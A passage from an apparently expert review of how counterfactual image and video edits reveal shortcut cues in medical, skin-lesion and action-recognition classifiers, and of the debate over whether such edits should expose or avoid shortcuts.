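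To see what distinguished the positive from the negative images, they trained generators to turn each kind into the other. The edits made the lungs more or less opaque, which is a real sign of the disease. But the edits also added or removed written annotations and the markers for the left and right sides of the body, and changed the brightness at the edges of the image. The classifiers reliably gave the edited images the new label.

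These generators learned to imitate the two sets of images without guidance from the classifiers. Their edits therefore show what a classifier could use, and a flip shows only that the changes together were enough to change the label. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that the edits altered most of the features their classifiers used, but the flips alone don't establish that.

They then tested individual cues by hand. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the expected direction and by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of an image also raised the odds. This cue arose because patients were positioned differently in the two collections. These tests are direct evidence of shortcuts because each one changes a chosen part of the image, rather than searching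 for any edit that flips the label.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other reasons for the poor results on new images. Simpler classifiers did no better. The drop in performance also remained when the researchers counted only the Spanish positives in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, a check they made because some of the patients' X-rays might have looked normal.

They conclude that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of disease. Half of it disappeared on new images, and some of the rest may also have come from shortcuts. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, and the difference in positioning also appeared in both. This makes their conclusion plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining performance depended on such cues. A network that performs well at a new hospital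 may therefore still be using a shortcut.

### What dermatologists saw in edited skin images

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used edits guided by the classifiers to examine five of them, including two smartphone apps. The classifiers distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that look like it. The researchers trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and image type (ordinary photographs or dermoscopic images, which are taken with an instrument that magnifies the skin).

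Each generator produced two versions of a lesion, one that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. Comparing these with each other, instead of with the original, reduces the risk of mistaking the generator's usual changes for the classifier's influence. DeGrave and colleagues also adjusted the training so that a generator would change only features that affected the classifier's output. They discarded edits that failed to flip the label or contained visible flaws, which could have removed cues that the generator drew badly.

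Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of image pairs in random order, without knowing which version the classifier had labelled malignant. They judged which image in each pair looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Use by dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Usually more malignant | Sign of melanoma |
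| Irregular pigment network | More malignant for three systems | Sign of melanoma |
| Hair around the lesion | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in photographs | No established use found |
| Pinker surrounding skin | More benign or more malignant, depending on the system | No established use found |
| Darker surrounding skin in photographs | More malignant | No established use found |

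A darker lesion was the most common difference and appeared in most pairs. The classifiers had therefore learned at least one recognised class feature alongside several questionable cues. How often a cue appeared doesn't show how important it was to the classifiers, because the frequencies also depend on what the generators tend to produce and what dermatologists notice. The dermatologists could have missed a faint change that had a large effect.

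DeGrave and colleagues checked one cue, colour, without a generator by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and running the classifiers again. DeepDerm classified the pinker images as benign more often, and the Scanoma app classified them as malignant more often, as the edits had suggested. Because the shift applied to the whole image, the result also supported the view that "pinker skin" reflected lighting or camera settings. The test confirms the effect of colour, though DeGrave and colleagues treat it as validating the features found in the edits generally. They had no reliable way to change hair or pigment networks in isolation, so the test doesn't confirm the effects of those features.

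The edits also couldn't separate skin tone from lighting. Darker surrounding skin pushed predictions towards melanoma, especially in a classifier trained only on light skin. Sometimes the darkening covered the skin evenly, and sometimes it followed a shadow or the edge of the lesion. The classifier may respond to dark skin, dim lighting or both. Photographs of the same lesion under different lighting would help to tell these apart.

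Hair may be a real class feature or a dataset shortcut. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that a classifier had made an "incorrect association" between hairiness and the likelihood of melanoma. The paper's account is more cautious and includes the possibility that hair indicates where on the body a lesion is. Similarly, brown spots on the surrounding skin may reflect past sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, but they don't appear in established diagnostic guidelines.

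Agreement with the dermatologists was also a poor guide to accuracy. Scanoma most often matched their choice of the more malignant-looking image in a pair, but other systems classified real images more accurately. An edit can therefore match a doctor's idea of melanoma even when the classifier often misclassifies images from real patients.

### Later medical studies

Later studies have relied on judgements from different kinds of experts. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models*, ophthalmologists and AI researchers assessed edits that added or removed signs of eye disease. They could judge whether an edited retina looked real, but not whether the classifier relied on the change. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024)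 of Google describe a process in which experts from several disciplines interpret the visual cues in generated images.

In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, researchers edited images of tumour tissue in increasing steps to change the prediction of a genetic feature called microsatellite instability. They then ran three independent classifiers on the edited images, and the predictions of all three shifted in the intended direction. This makes it unlikely that the edits exploited a weakness in a single network. But all three classifiers were trained on the same collection of colorectal cancer images, so their predictions could have shifted because they relied on the same shortcut.

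## What edits of videos have shown about actions and their context

Action recognition is the task of labelling what people in a video are doing. The label names a movement, but certain places, objects, clothing and other people tend to appear with that movement, and most of these cues are visible in a single frame. For example, someone standing by a pool in a swimsuit is probably about to swim, so a classifier that labels such a clip "swimming" will usually be right, even if it has learned nothing about strokes. *InstrAct* (2026) treats objects in instructional videos as a shortcut of this kind.

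Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* that a network trained on only three frames per video reached 83% accuracy on UCF101, a collection of clips showing 101 actions. The same kind of network reached only 49% on HMDB51, even with eight frames per video and just 51 actions to tell apart, so still frames seem to reveal more about the action in some datasets than in others.

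A movement that accompanies an action can also be a shortcut, and editing a single image could never reveal it. For example, when one person kicks, the other often steps back, and a classifier may learn the step instead of the kick.

### How BTTF edits a movement

Wang and colleagues argue that the usual method for images, partly noising the original and then denoising it, doesn't suit actions, because the last part of the denoising mainly determines texture and a new movement has to take shape earlier. Editing frame by frame works no better. It flipped only 28% of the labels on their synthetic clips of moving objects, where no single frame reveals the label.

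Their own method, BTTF, searches among whole videos. Its generator, Wan-I2V, turns a still image into a short clip. For a given image, the clip depends only on the random noise the generator starts from, so each choice of noise gives one possible continuation of the same first moment. BTTF looks for a continuation with the target label:

1. It takes the first frame of the original clip and starts every new clip from it.
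2. It draws random noise and adjusts it until the generator roughly reproduces the original. To do this, it minimises $\lVert \hat z_0-z_i\rVert_1$, where $\hat z_0$ is the generator's output in compressed form and $z_i$ is the original clip in the same form.
3. It keeps adjusting the same noise, but now to raise the classifier's confidence in the target class. It begins with a crude one-step denoising and works up to 15 steps, with 100 adjustments at each stage.

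The loss in the third step is

$$-\log \hat y_c+\lambda\,\frac{1}{9N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl\lVert G(\hat x_n)-G(x_n)\bigr\rVert_F^2$$

Here $\hat y_c$ is the classifier's confidence in the target class, and $x_n$ and $\hat x_n$ are matching frames of the original and edited clips, each $N$ frames long. $G$ is a three-by-three table of how strongly red, green and blue occur together across a frame. This style penalty ignores position, so it stays small when an object moves across the picture but grows when a green lawn turns white. When Wang and colleagues left the penalty out, picture quality fell sharply.

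The loss does not penalize movement for departing from the original. An edit stays close to the original because the search starts there and both clips share a first frame. For the action classifier, Wang and colleagues set the number of rounds in the second step by hand, between 0 and 40, using fewer when the original and target classes are very different. One four-second clip takes about two hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

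### Edits towards "kicking"

Wang and colleagues edited clips towards "kicking" using an action classifier trained on NTU RGB+D, a collection of clips in 60 action classes. In the edited clips, someone stepped backwards and nobody kicked, but the classifier still labelled them "kicking". The researchers found a likely reason in the training data, where many "kicking" clips show one person kicking while another moves back to dodge.

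They conclude that the classifier mistakes the retreat for the kick. The training clips make this plausible, and a random weakness in the network probably wouldn't produce the same recognisable movement each time. Nobody planted the cue, and few people would have thought to look for it.

Still, the evidence is thin. Wang and colleagues report that they saw the retreat "consistently", but they don't count the edits, or the training clips that contain a dodge. The classifier is also weak. Its accuracy of 54.2% is far above chance for 60 classes, but it mislabels nearly half of ordinary clips. A better classifier trained on the same data might not make this mistake.

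They also report no test on real clips of a retreat without a kick, which would show whether a retreat is enough to produce the label, or on real clips of a kick without a retreat, which would show whether the classifier also responds to the kicking leg. It may well do so, since the generator may have produced a backward step simply because that is easier to generate than a fast kick at only eight frames per second.

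The search itself could have added some of the stepping, as it added a needless sidestep to the "cheer" clip made without the method's second stage. "Kicking" often involves two people, so it is far from any single-person action, and under the paper's rule of thumb such edits get fewer rounds of that stage. But needless steps would probably go in various directions, and these all went backwards.

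### What a fixed first frame keeps out

BTTF is well suited to finding a shortcut like the retreat, because it can change what people do after the first frame, but it is poorly suited to finding one in the scenery. Suppose a classifier labels any clip with snow as "skiing", and the original shows someone standing in a kitchen. The edited clip has to start in that kitchen, so snow could only appear if it came into view later, and the style penalty would count against the change in colour. Clothing, furniture and anything the person is already holding are almost as hard to change.

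Wang and colleagues keep the scene constant in BTTF because they want edits that stay close to the original. If a classifier relied mainly on the background to label clips as skiing, the search might fail, or it might flip the label with a faint pattern or a skiing movement that has a small effect on the classifier. A skiing movement would be the most misleading result, because it would look like evidence that the classifier had learned to recognise skiing. An unchanged background in a BTTF clip is therefore no evidence that the classifier ignores backgrounds, and the method could hardly test a suspicion like the one about the background in LD-ViCE's pouring clips.

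### Removing the person or swapping the background

Researchers can test for background shortcuts more directly by altering real videos in a way they have chosen beforehand. Chung, Wu and Russakovsky (2022), in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, did this for 74 classifiers trained on Kinetics-400, a large collection of clips showing 400 actions. Their Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT) cuts the people out of each clip and makes three kinds of test video:

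- **Background only:** a second network fills the gap where the person was.
- **Human only:** the person moves against a plain, uniform colour.
- **Action swap:** the person appears on the background of another clip, which may show the same action or a different one.

The classifiers kept about 70% of their original accuracy when the person was removed from the videos, but only about 30% when the background was removed. These figures don't measure exactly how much the classifiers rely on the person or the background, because a classifier might use the background only when no person is visible, and a person on a blank background looks unlike anything in the training data.

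The action swap is more informative because both cues are present and they disagree. On average, the classifiers gave the person's action as the label for 16.8% of clips and the background's action for 29.5%. The results for SlowFast, one of the more accurate classifiers, show how much depends on the choice of background:

| Background comes from | Labelled with the person's action | Labelled with the background's action |
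|---|---|---|
| Another clip of the same action | 69.6% | (same action) |
| An action in a similar setting | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| A random other action | 18.2% | 33.6% |
| An action in a very different setting | 15.4% | 40.0% |

The first row is a control. Compared with SlowFast's 78.1% accuracy on unaltered clips, it shows that cutting and pasting alone has a limited effect on accuracy. The large drop comes from the mismatch between the person and the scene.

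HAT counts objects that a person is handling as background, which makes backgrounds look more influential than they are. If someone is drinking coffee, the mug stays behind when the person is cut out, and it is missing when the person is pasted into a new scene. Some of the "background" effect therefore comes from objects. Relying on the mug is still a shortcut, because a mug is not the act of drinking, so this detail mainly affects conclusions about which shortcuts the classifiers use, rather than whether they use them.

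More training data helped only partly. Chung and colleagues compared two versions of a large classifier, one of which was first trained on a much bigger video collection. That version predicted the person's action more often (25.2% against 19.5%), but it also predicted the background's action slightly more often (32.1% against 30.8%), so it had become better at recognising both.

### Static cues on the person

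Replacing the background leaves the person's clothes, equipment and posture unchanged. Li and colleagues used three tests to separate the effects of these features from those of movement. In the first, they put the moving person on an unrelated background, either a photograph, a generated picture or stripes. In the second, they repeated one frame of such a clip, so that nothing moved. In the third, they put the moving person on stripes and added a motionless person cut from another video, so the two figures often suggested different actions.

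They ran the tests on a Video Swin Transformer, the type of network that Wang and colleagues later used. They also tested two training methods meant to reduce bias. FAME pastes the moving parts of training clips onto other backgrounds. StillMix blends still frames into unrelated training clips without changing the clips' labels, choosing frames that a single-frame network can label confidently. These are the accuracies on HMDB51:

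| Test clip | Ordinary training | FAME | StillMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.9% | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| New background, person moving | 43.9% | 51.4% | 51.8% |
| New background, one frozen frame | 20.5% | 26.9% | 13.4% |
| Stripes, moving person and frozen person | 36.6% | 39.6% | 47.4% |

The ordinary network's accuracy fell by 30 percentage points when the background was replaced. People still confirmed the labelled action in 86% of these clips, but their task was easier than the network's because they only had to say whether the moving parts showed a named action.

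The clips in the third row contain no movement, so a lower score is better. The ordinary network got a fifth of them right. Li and colleagues take this as a measure of static bias in the foreground, which is a little harsh, because a frame from the middle of a golf swing shows a posture that belongs to the action, and a person could often name it too. The test with a second, motionless person gives better evidence of this bias. The network scored 41.4% with stripes alone, and adding the motionless person lowered that by almost five points, although the added person may also have distracted from the moving one or covered part of them.

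FAME's results show how one shortcut can replace another. FAME made the network better at recognising actions against new backgrounds, but the network also recognised more of the frozen frames, so part of the improvement probably came from clothing, equipment and posture. Accuracy on unaltered clips barely changed with either method, so the ordinary test score alone would not have revealed these effects.

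### Movement that a classifier detects but doesn't use

A classifier may fail to use a movement because it can't detect the movement, or because it detects the movement but gives it no weight. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents DANCE, a classifier that lets researchers distinguish these two cases. DANCE first scores a clip on a list of concepts, which are objects, scenes and sequences of body poses. It then computes each action's score as a weighted sum of the concept scores, so a researcher can switch off one concept and see how the action scores change.

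DANCE classified one clip of a cricket shot as "table tennis shot", mainly because of a scene concept named "table tennis club". Switching that concept off changed the prediction to "cricket shot". This intervention shows that the concept's score caused the error, although a concept's name can be misleading, as "tracks" was in the railway-car study.

Lee and colleagues ran DANCE on the UCF101 versions of Li and colleagues' swapped-background clips. In clips of a volleyball spike, a relevant pose concept was active, but its weight for that action was zero. Raising the weight to one corrected 98 clips and caused one new error. The weight was probably zero because training penalised large weights and, in clips with their original backgrounds, other cues were enough to identify the action.

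*Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) looks for the few frames that are enough to keep the label of a classifier without named concepts. The method replaces each frame it drops with a copy of the nearest one it keeps, which stops the movement in between. On kitchen videos filmed from the cook's point of view, the search kept an average of 0.8 out of 8 frames for the verb "wash", and the classifier remained about 90% confident. A nearly motionless clip was enough to keep the label, perhaps because a sink and wet hands were in view.

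Vasu and colleagues rightly call "wash" a candidate shortcut that still needs testing. Their search selected frames for preserving the label, so the classifier's high confidence in those frames has the same weakness as its confidence in a finished counterfactual edit.

How much a classifier relies on still frames also varies with the labels. On a larger set of kitchen videos, about a quarter of the frames was enough to preserve the predicted verb in 98% of clips. On Something-Something V2, whose labels include pushing an object from left to right and from right to left, a similar share preserved the prediction in only 13% of clips. A classifier seems more likely to use movement when the labels can't be told apart without it.

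### Video-language models

Much recent work tests video-language models, which answer written questions about a video in words. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) showed several models HAT's action-swap clips and gave them five answers to choose from: the person's action, the action associated with the background, and three random others.

| Model | Chose the person's action | Chose the background's action |
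|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only (video classifier) | 35.8% | 55.4% |
| CLIP (sees one frame) | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| SigLIP2 (sees one frame) | 25.5% | 58.9% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 40.3% | 48.8% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 45.7% | 48.4% |

The two versions of InternVL3, a video-language model, did better than the rest, but both still chose the background more often than the person. Making the model almost ten times larger hardly reduced the background errors. Giving it more frames reduced them, which fits Chung and colleagues' finding that classifiers trained on fewer frames tended to rely more on the background.

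The size of the bias depends on the scene. When CLIP could choose among all 400 actions, it labelled 89% of clips with a weather-forecast background "presenting weather forecast", regardless of who was in front of it. It labelled no clips with a clarinet-playing background "playing clarinet", since people play the clarinet in many different places. The "cutting pineapple" and "cleaning toilet" backgrounds also had a strong effect. HAT's treatment of objects probably matters in these two cases, because the pineapple or the toilet is still in the picture.

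Instructions helped somewhat. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini a neutral question, it chose the action that matched the background in 51.4% of clips and the action the person was performing in 39.1%. With the best of 20 automatically written prompts, which told it to ignore where the video takes place, it chose the background's action in 41.6% and the person's in 46.7%.

Pasted clips look artificial, so a test on real footage is stronger evidence. For *Learning to Deny*, Abdullah, Azad and Rawat (2026) collected videos that show the usual setting of an action but not the action, such as a person sitting near a piano without playing, or basketball players who dribble and pass but never dunk. Each question had 11 options, including the missing action and the correct answer, "None".

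Most of the models recognised more than 90% of actions that did take place. On the misleading clips, the best model, VideoLLaMA3-7B, chose "None" 51.5% of the time, and most of the others did so between 20% and 35% of the time. People got 86.6% right, but they only had to judge whether one named action was absent. Models that write out their reasoning before answering mostly did worse. Kimi-VL's standard version scored 29.6% and its reasoning version 20.9%. Ovis2.5-9B was an exception, improving from 34.1% to 40.4% with reasoning.

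Some of these failures could reflect a bias against answering "None". A result from Abdullah and colleagues suggests that this isn't the main cause, at least for Ovis2.5-9B. When they replaced the correct answer for ordinary UCF101 clips with a "none of the choices" option, the model picked that option 78.7% of the time. It rejected wrong actions much less often when one of them matched the scene. Many models also came close to their usual accuracy when the answer that matched the scene was replaced with a random one.

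In *CounterVid*, Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) generated sets of clips that start from the same frame and then show different actions, so the opening scene can't reveal the action. InternVL3-9B identified the action in 65.3% of multiple-choice questions. When several of these clips ran one after another and the model had to say whether a proposed order was right, it scored only 53.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Training on such clips raised that score to 84.7%. Poppi and colleagues caution that the model may have learned a new shortcut, using flaws left by the video generator, though it also improved on several benchmarks made by other researchers.

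The video-language models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the only commercial one is GPT-4o mini, a small model even when it was released. The results show that the bias found in classifiers also appeared in video-language models, and that neither larger size nor written reasoning reliably removed it. It is still unclear how strongly the bias affects the leading models of late 2026.

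## What counts as a class feature, and whether edits should avoid shortcuts

When Wang and colleagues edited clips towards "kicking", the people in them stepped backwards but didn't kick. Another method could have ruled out the backward step and kept searching for an edit in which someone kicked. Researchers disagree about which edit explains the classifier better, partly because they want explanations for different purposes.

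### The argument for exposing shortcuts

Bender and colleagues hold that a counterfactual edit must reveal how the classifier works. If a classifier relies on the background, the edit must change the background clearly enough for a person to notice. They take their standards from Swartout and Moore, who set out in 1993 what explanations of expert systems should achieve. Swartout and Moore considered a misleading explanation worse than none. For example, if a classifier relies on a watermark but the edit changes only a smile, a developer has no reason to look for the watermark.

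Wang and colleagues reach a similar position because they criticise outside guidance. For the same reason, they give their video generator one neutral prompt, such as "This is a synthetic video", for every clip in a dataset. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* goes further and uses no generator. Its method builds each edit from causal explanations already obtained from the same classifier, so a researcher can trace every change back to one of them. The paper describes this as auditing a model rather than synthesising an image.

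### The argument for avoiding them

Qiao and colleagues accept that a classifier may rely on spurious factors, but they argue that changing those factors rarely gives people an explanation they can use. For example, when an edit switches the prediction for a traffic sign between "stop" and "go", they consider a change to the sign's content far more informative than a change to its shape.

Qiao and colleagues also blame spurious factors for ugly edits. When ACE made young faces look old, some women got dark patches on their chins. The researchers attribute the patches to the link between beards and age among the men in the data.

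Their method, CECAS, uses the same kind of search as ACE but adds a penalty for changing spurious factors:

1. It takes the features that the classifier computes before its final layer and splits them into two parts at right angles to each other. One part is meant to hold the causal factors and the other the spurious ones.
2. It trains an auxiliary classifier to predict the label from the spurious part alone.
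3. During the search, it compares the auxiliary classifier's output for the original image, $z$, with its output for the edited image, $z'$, and penalises any difference.
4. It runs a second search with an L1 penalty to locate the pixels that need to change, and then restores the rest by repainting.

The third step minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}\bigl(F(x');y'\bigr)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_S(z,z')$$

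where $F$ is the classifier with ACE's noising and denoising in front of it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. CECAS flipped 99.4% of labels for smiles, about the same as ACE, and 90% between sorrel horses and zebras, where ACE managed 77%.

Qiao and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the edits, partly on whether the changed regions were causally relevant to the label. CECAS had the best average rating on seven of eight datasets. But edits score higher when they make sense for the label, so an edit that correctly showed the classifier relying on a watermark would score poorly.

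CECAS's method of identifying spurious factors is also questionable. It assumes that the causal factors determine the label and that the spurious factors are independent of the causal ones. Taken literally, the spurious factors then can't predict the label, and the auxiliary classifier has nothing to learn. Shortcuts are a problem because they are not independent of the class features, as with the watermark and the smile. Splitting the features into orthogonal parts can still produce one that predicts the label, but nothing guarantees that this part contains the shortcuts and the other contains the class features.

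The chin patches illustrate what the two sides disagree about. If the age classifier uses a dark chin as a sign of age, the patches accurately show a flaw in the classifier, and CECAS hides it. If the generator added the patches independently of the classifier, removing them is an improvement. Comparing the finished faces can't settle which is true.

### Drawing a disease for a classifier that looks for a dot

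Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoDEx*, steered edits away from a shortcut that they had planted themselves. They used chest X-rays, some of which showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They put a black dot in the centre of 90% of the X-rays with effusion and 10% of the healthy ones. The classifier learned to look for the dot and little else:

| X-rays | Classified correctly |
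|---|---|
| Effusion, dot | 97% |
| Effusion, no dot | 2.2% |
| Healthy, dot | 8% |
| Healthy, no dot | 100% |

An ordinary guided search mostly added or removed the dot. DeCoDEx brings in a second network, trained to detect the dot, and minimises

$$\lambda_c\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda_d\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}+\lambda_p\mathcal{L}_{\text{perc}}$$

The detector term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}$ penalises changes to the dot, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{perc}}$ keeps the image recognisable as the same patient. About 98% of the edits left the dot unchanged with the detector, compared with 26% without it. Every edit flipped the label, and the examples show changes in the lower corners of the lungs, where effusion appears.

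These explanations don't describe the classifier in the table, although Fathi and colleagues call them accurate. The classifier recognises effusion in only 2.2% of real X-rays that show it without a dot. If edited X-rays of the same kind flip the label every time, they must contain something that most real ones lack. The edits may exaggerate the signs of disease or include a faint adversarial pattern. Fathi and colleagues mention small changes throughout their edited images, which would fit an adversarial pattern.

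In the earlier $2c+6s$ example, by contrast, a search that couldn't change the watermark could not flip the label. It is suspicious when edits avoid a classifier's main cue and still flip the label every time.

The same edits were more useful as training data. After Fathi and colleagues added 200 of them to the training set, accuracy rose from 8% to 53% on healthy X-rays with a dot, and from 2% to 12% on effusion X-rays without one. Adding 200 unsteered edits instead gave 17% and 0%. When the shortcut was real medical devices in the X-rays, the gains were only about one percentage point, but that classifier was already much less biased. The detector's influence helps in training because the picture has to match its label, whatever the old classifier relied on.

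### Winning acceptance or changing the outcome

Research on automated decisions about people has a similar dispute. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, where the model's prediction changes, from improvement, where the real outcome changes. In the paper's example, a hospital uses a model to predict which visitors have Covid. Cough drops could improve a coughing visitor's prediction without making the visitor any less infectious, while vaccination would lower the actual risk.

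A standard counterfactual explanation looks only for acceptance, so it may recommend the cough drops. ICR looks for the cheapest action $a$ that satisfies

$$P\bigl(Y^{\text{post}}=1\mid do(a),\,x^{\text{pre}}\bigr)\ge\bar\gamma$$

Here $x^{\text{pre}}$ describes the person before acting, $Y^{\text{post}}=1$ means the real outcome afterwards is good, and $\bar\gamma$ is the required probability. $do(a)$ means that the person actually carries out the action. Estimating the probability of a good outcome requires knowing which variables cause which, and ICR considers only actions on causes of the outcome.

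König and colleagues tested this on simulated job applicants, with a model that predicted programming skill from causes such as a degree and from indicators such as activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The standard method recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as more commits, and almost nobody became more skilled. ICR recommended a degree or more experience, which takes much more effort.

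They also show when improvement leads to acceptance. Suppose the model's average score after the action equals the probability of improvement, $\gamma$, and the model accepts people who score above a threshold $t$. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most $t$. If $\eta$ is the share accepted, then $\gamma\le\eta+(1-\eta)t$, and so

$$\eta\ge\frac{\gamma-t}{1-t}$$

With $\gamma=0.95$ and $t=0.5$, at least 90% of people who follow ICR's advice are accepted. When König and colleagues trained other models on the same data, those models usually rejected people who had followed the standard advice but still accepted most who had followed ICR's. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) shows that applicants' own actions can also make standard advice stop working, by changing the data used to update the model. It recommends against relying on standard counterfactuals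 for advice.

König and colleagues say an explanation should be true to the model if a person wants to contest a decision, and true to the real process if they want advice. In their example, someone is refused entry to an event because the model associates their country of origin with Covid. Advice to get vaccinated would hide that person's grounds for a complaint, so König and colleagues suggest also showing explanations that reveal the association.

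This distinction resolves much of the dispute about images. Bender and colleagues want to find faults in a classifier, and steering edits away from shortcuts would hide some of those faults. Qiao and colleagues want meaningful changes, which are suitable for advice or training data, but they go too far in concluding that their edits give a more causally grounded understanding of the classifier's own decisions. Steering also requires knowledge from outside the classifier. ICR uses a causal model and DeCoDEx uses a detector for a known artefact, but CECAS relies only on its assumption about independence.

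The parallel doesn't extend to the definition of a class feature, because a feature can be useless for advice and still be the right thing to recognise in a picture. Suppressing a cough doesn't cure the infection that causes it, but the cough is still reasonable evidence for a diagnosis. Similarly, fluid visible on an X-ray is a consequence of disease, and a classifier that relies on it works as its developers intended.

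### Predictive patterns that people can't see

Both sides assume that someone can look at a change and tell whether it belongs to the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a reason to doubt this. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With labels $y$ of −1 or 1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

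$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if this agreement survives the worst small change $\delta$ that an attacker could make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test predicts the label on ordinary images, but an invisible change can reverse it.

To find out whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image very slightly until a standard classifier gave it a randomly chosen label. They then saved the image under that label, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. It got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% on a reduced version of ImageNet.

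A second version of the experiment is more convincing. It gave all images in a class the same wrong label, so that all dogs might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible dogs would then label real dogs "cat" and fail the test. Accuracy was lower, at 43.7% and 64.4%, but still far too high for a network that had learned only from what people can see. The faint changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

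Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on faint patterns, explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This is a problem for Bender and colleagues and for Qiao and colleagues. SCE exposes visible shortcuts, but its generator and its smoothed copy of the classifier are both designed to suppress faint patterns, including any that the original classifier uses.

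A pattern can predict the label on new images without being a class feature, though. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so a watermark that appeared in both would pass the same test. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates faint patterns tied to visible class features from those that are independent artefacts of the dataset. The first kind might include fine fur texture, and the second might include traces of a particular camera's image compression. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use these patterns in their own categories if they could recognise them. People would probably use fur texture but not compression traces.

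Some adversarial edits contain no pattern that is useful for ordinary images. Nakkiran constructed examples of these, and a new network trained on them can't learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such edits "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights.

### Training on counterfactuals with the wrong labels

Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, repeated the experiment with counterfactual edits instead of attacks. For a target label $\tilde y$, their search minimises

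$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}(x',\tilde y)-\tau\,\hat q(x',\tilde y)+\beta\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_0$$

The estimate $\hat q$ is higher for images typical of the target class, and the last term is the number of values changed. Sadiku and colleagues then trained a network on the edited images, with the target classes as their labels.

They used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds in which the background usually matches the bird. The hardest group is water birds on land, with only 56 training images. The table shows accuracy on unedited test photographs:

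| Training images | All photographs | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 87.6% | 65.0% |
| PGD attack, L2 budget | 86.1% | 56.6% |
| PGD attack, limit on each value | 86.0% | 61.7% |
| Counterfactuals without the plausibility term | 88.6% | 63.0% |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 86.5% | 76.1% |

Compared with ordinary training, the plausible counterfactuals raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points and lowered overall accuracy by one point. Sadiku and colleagues conclude that these edits guide a network towards the meaning of the class and away from the background. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the network highlight the bird, which supports this conclusion.

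Random labels may explain some of the effect. Sadiku and colleagues' formal definition requires every target label to be wrong, but they describe choosing targets at random, which leaves about half the labels correct when there are two classes. Random labels break the link between the original background and the label, so a network can't learn it from the unedited parts of the picture. But the attacks also had random targets and did worse than ordinary training on the hardest group, so the content of the edits seems to matter too.

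It is less clear that this content is meaningful to people. Sadiku and colleagues magnified the changes 40 times to make them visible in their illustration. A viewer would still see the original bird, so the edits resemble the invisible patterns of Ilyas and colleagues more than a redrawn smile. The benefit may also depend on the dataset. On photographs of large and small dogs, where the shortcut is an outdoor or indoor setting, overall accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 83.1% for ordinary training. Sadiku and colleagues claim better worst-group accuracy than ordinary training only on Waterbirds.

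Even so, the result shows that an edit can flip a biased classifier, still look to everyone like its original class, and contain information that helps a new network recognise the target class. When an oracle labels such an edit a false counterfactual, the label is correct about what the picture shows, but it doesn't prove that the change was meaningless.

### When context is legitimate evidence

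Statisticians call a correlation spurious if neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that machine-learning papers seldom apply this definition. Instead, researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, differs from what a person would use, or causes harm.

These objections often apply to the same cue. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia classifier, studied by Zech and colleagues, that used a metal token placed on patients during X-rays. The token has nothing to do with the lungs, its position varies between hospitals, no doctor would use it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone. Other cues are harder to judge. The invisible patterns in CIFAR-10 work on new images from the same source, but people wouldn't use them. An applicant's race may help predict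 grades but still be an unacceptable basis for a decision.

A correlation can also be reliable without being causal. Bell and Wang point out that the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Lighting up the sky wouldn't change the tide, but the brightness of the night still predicts it fairly well.

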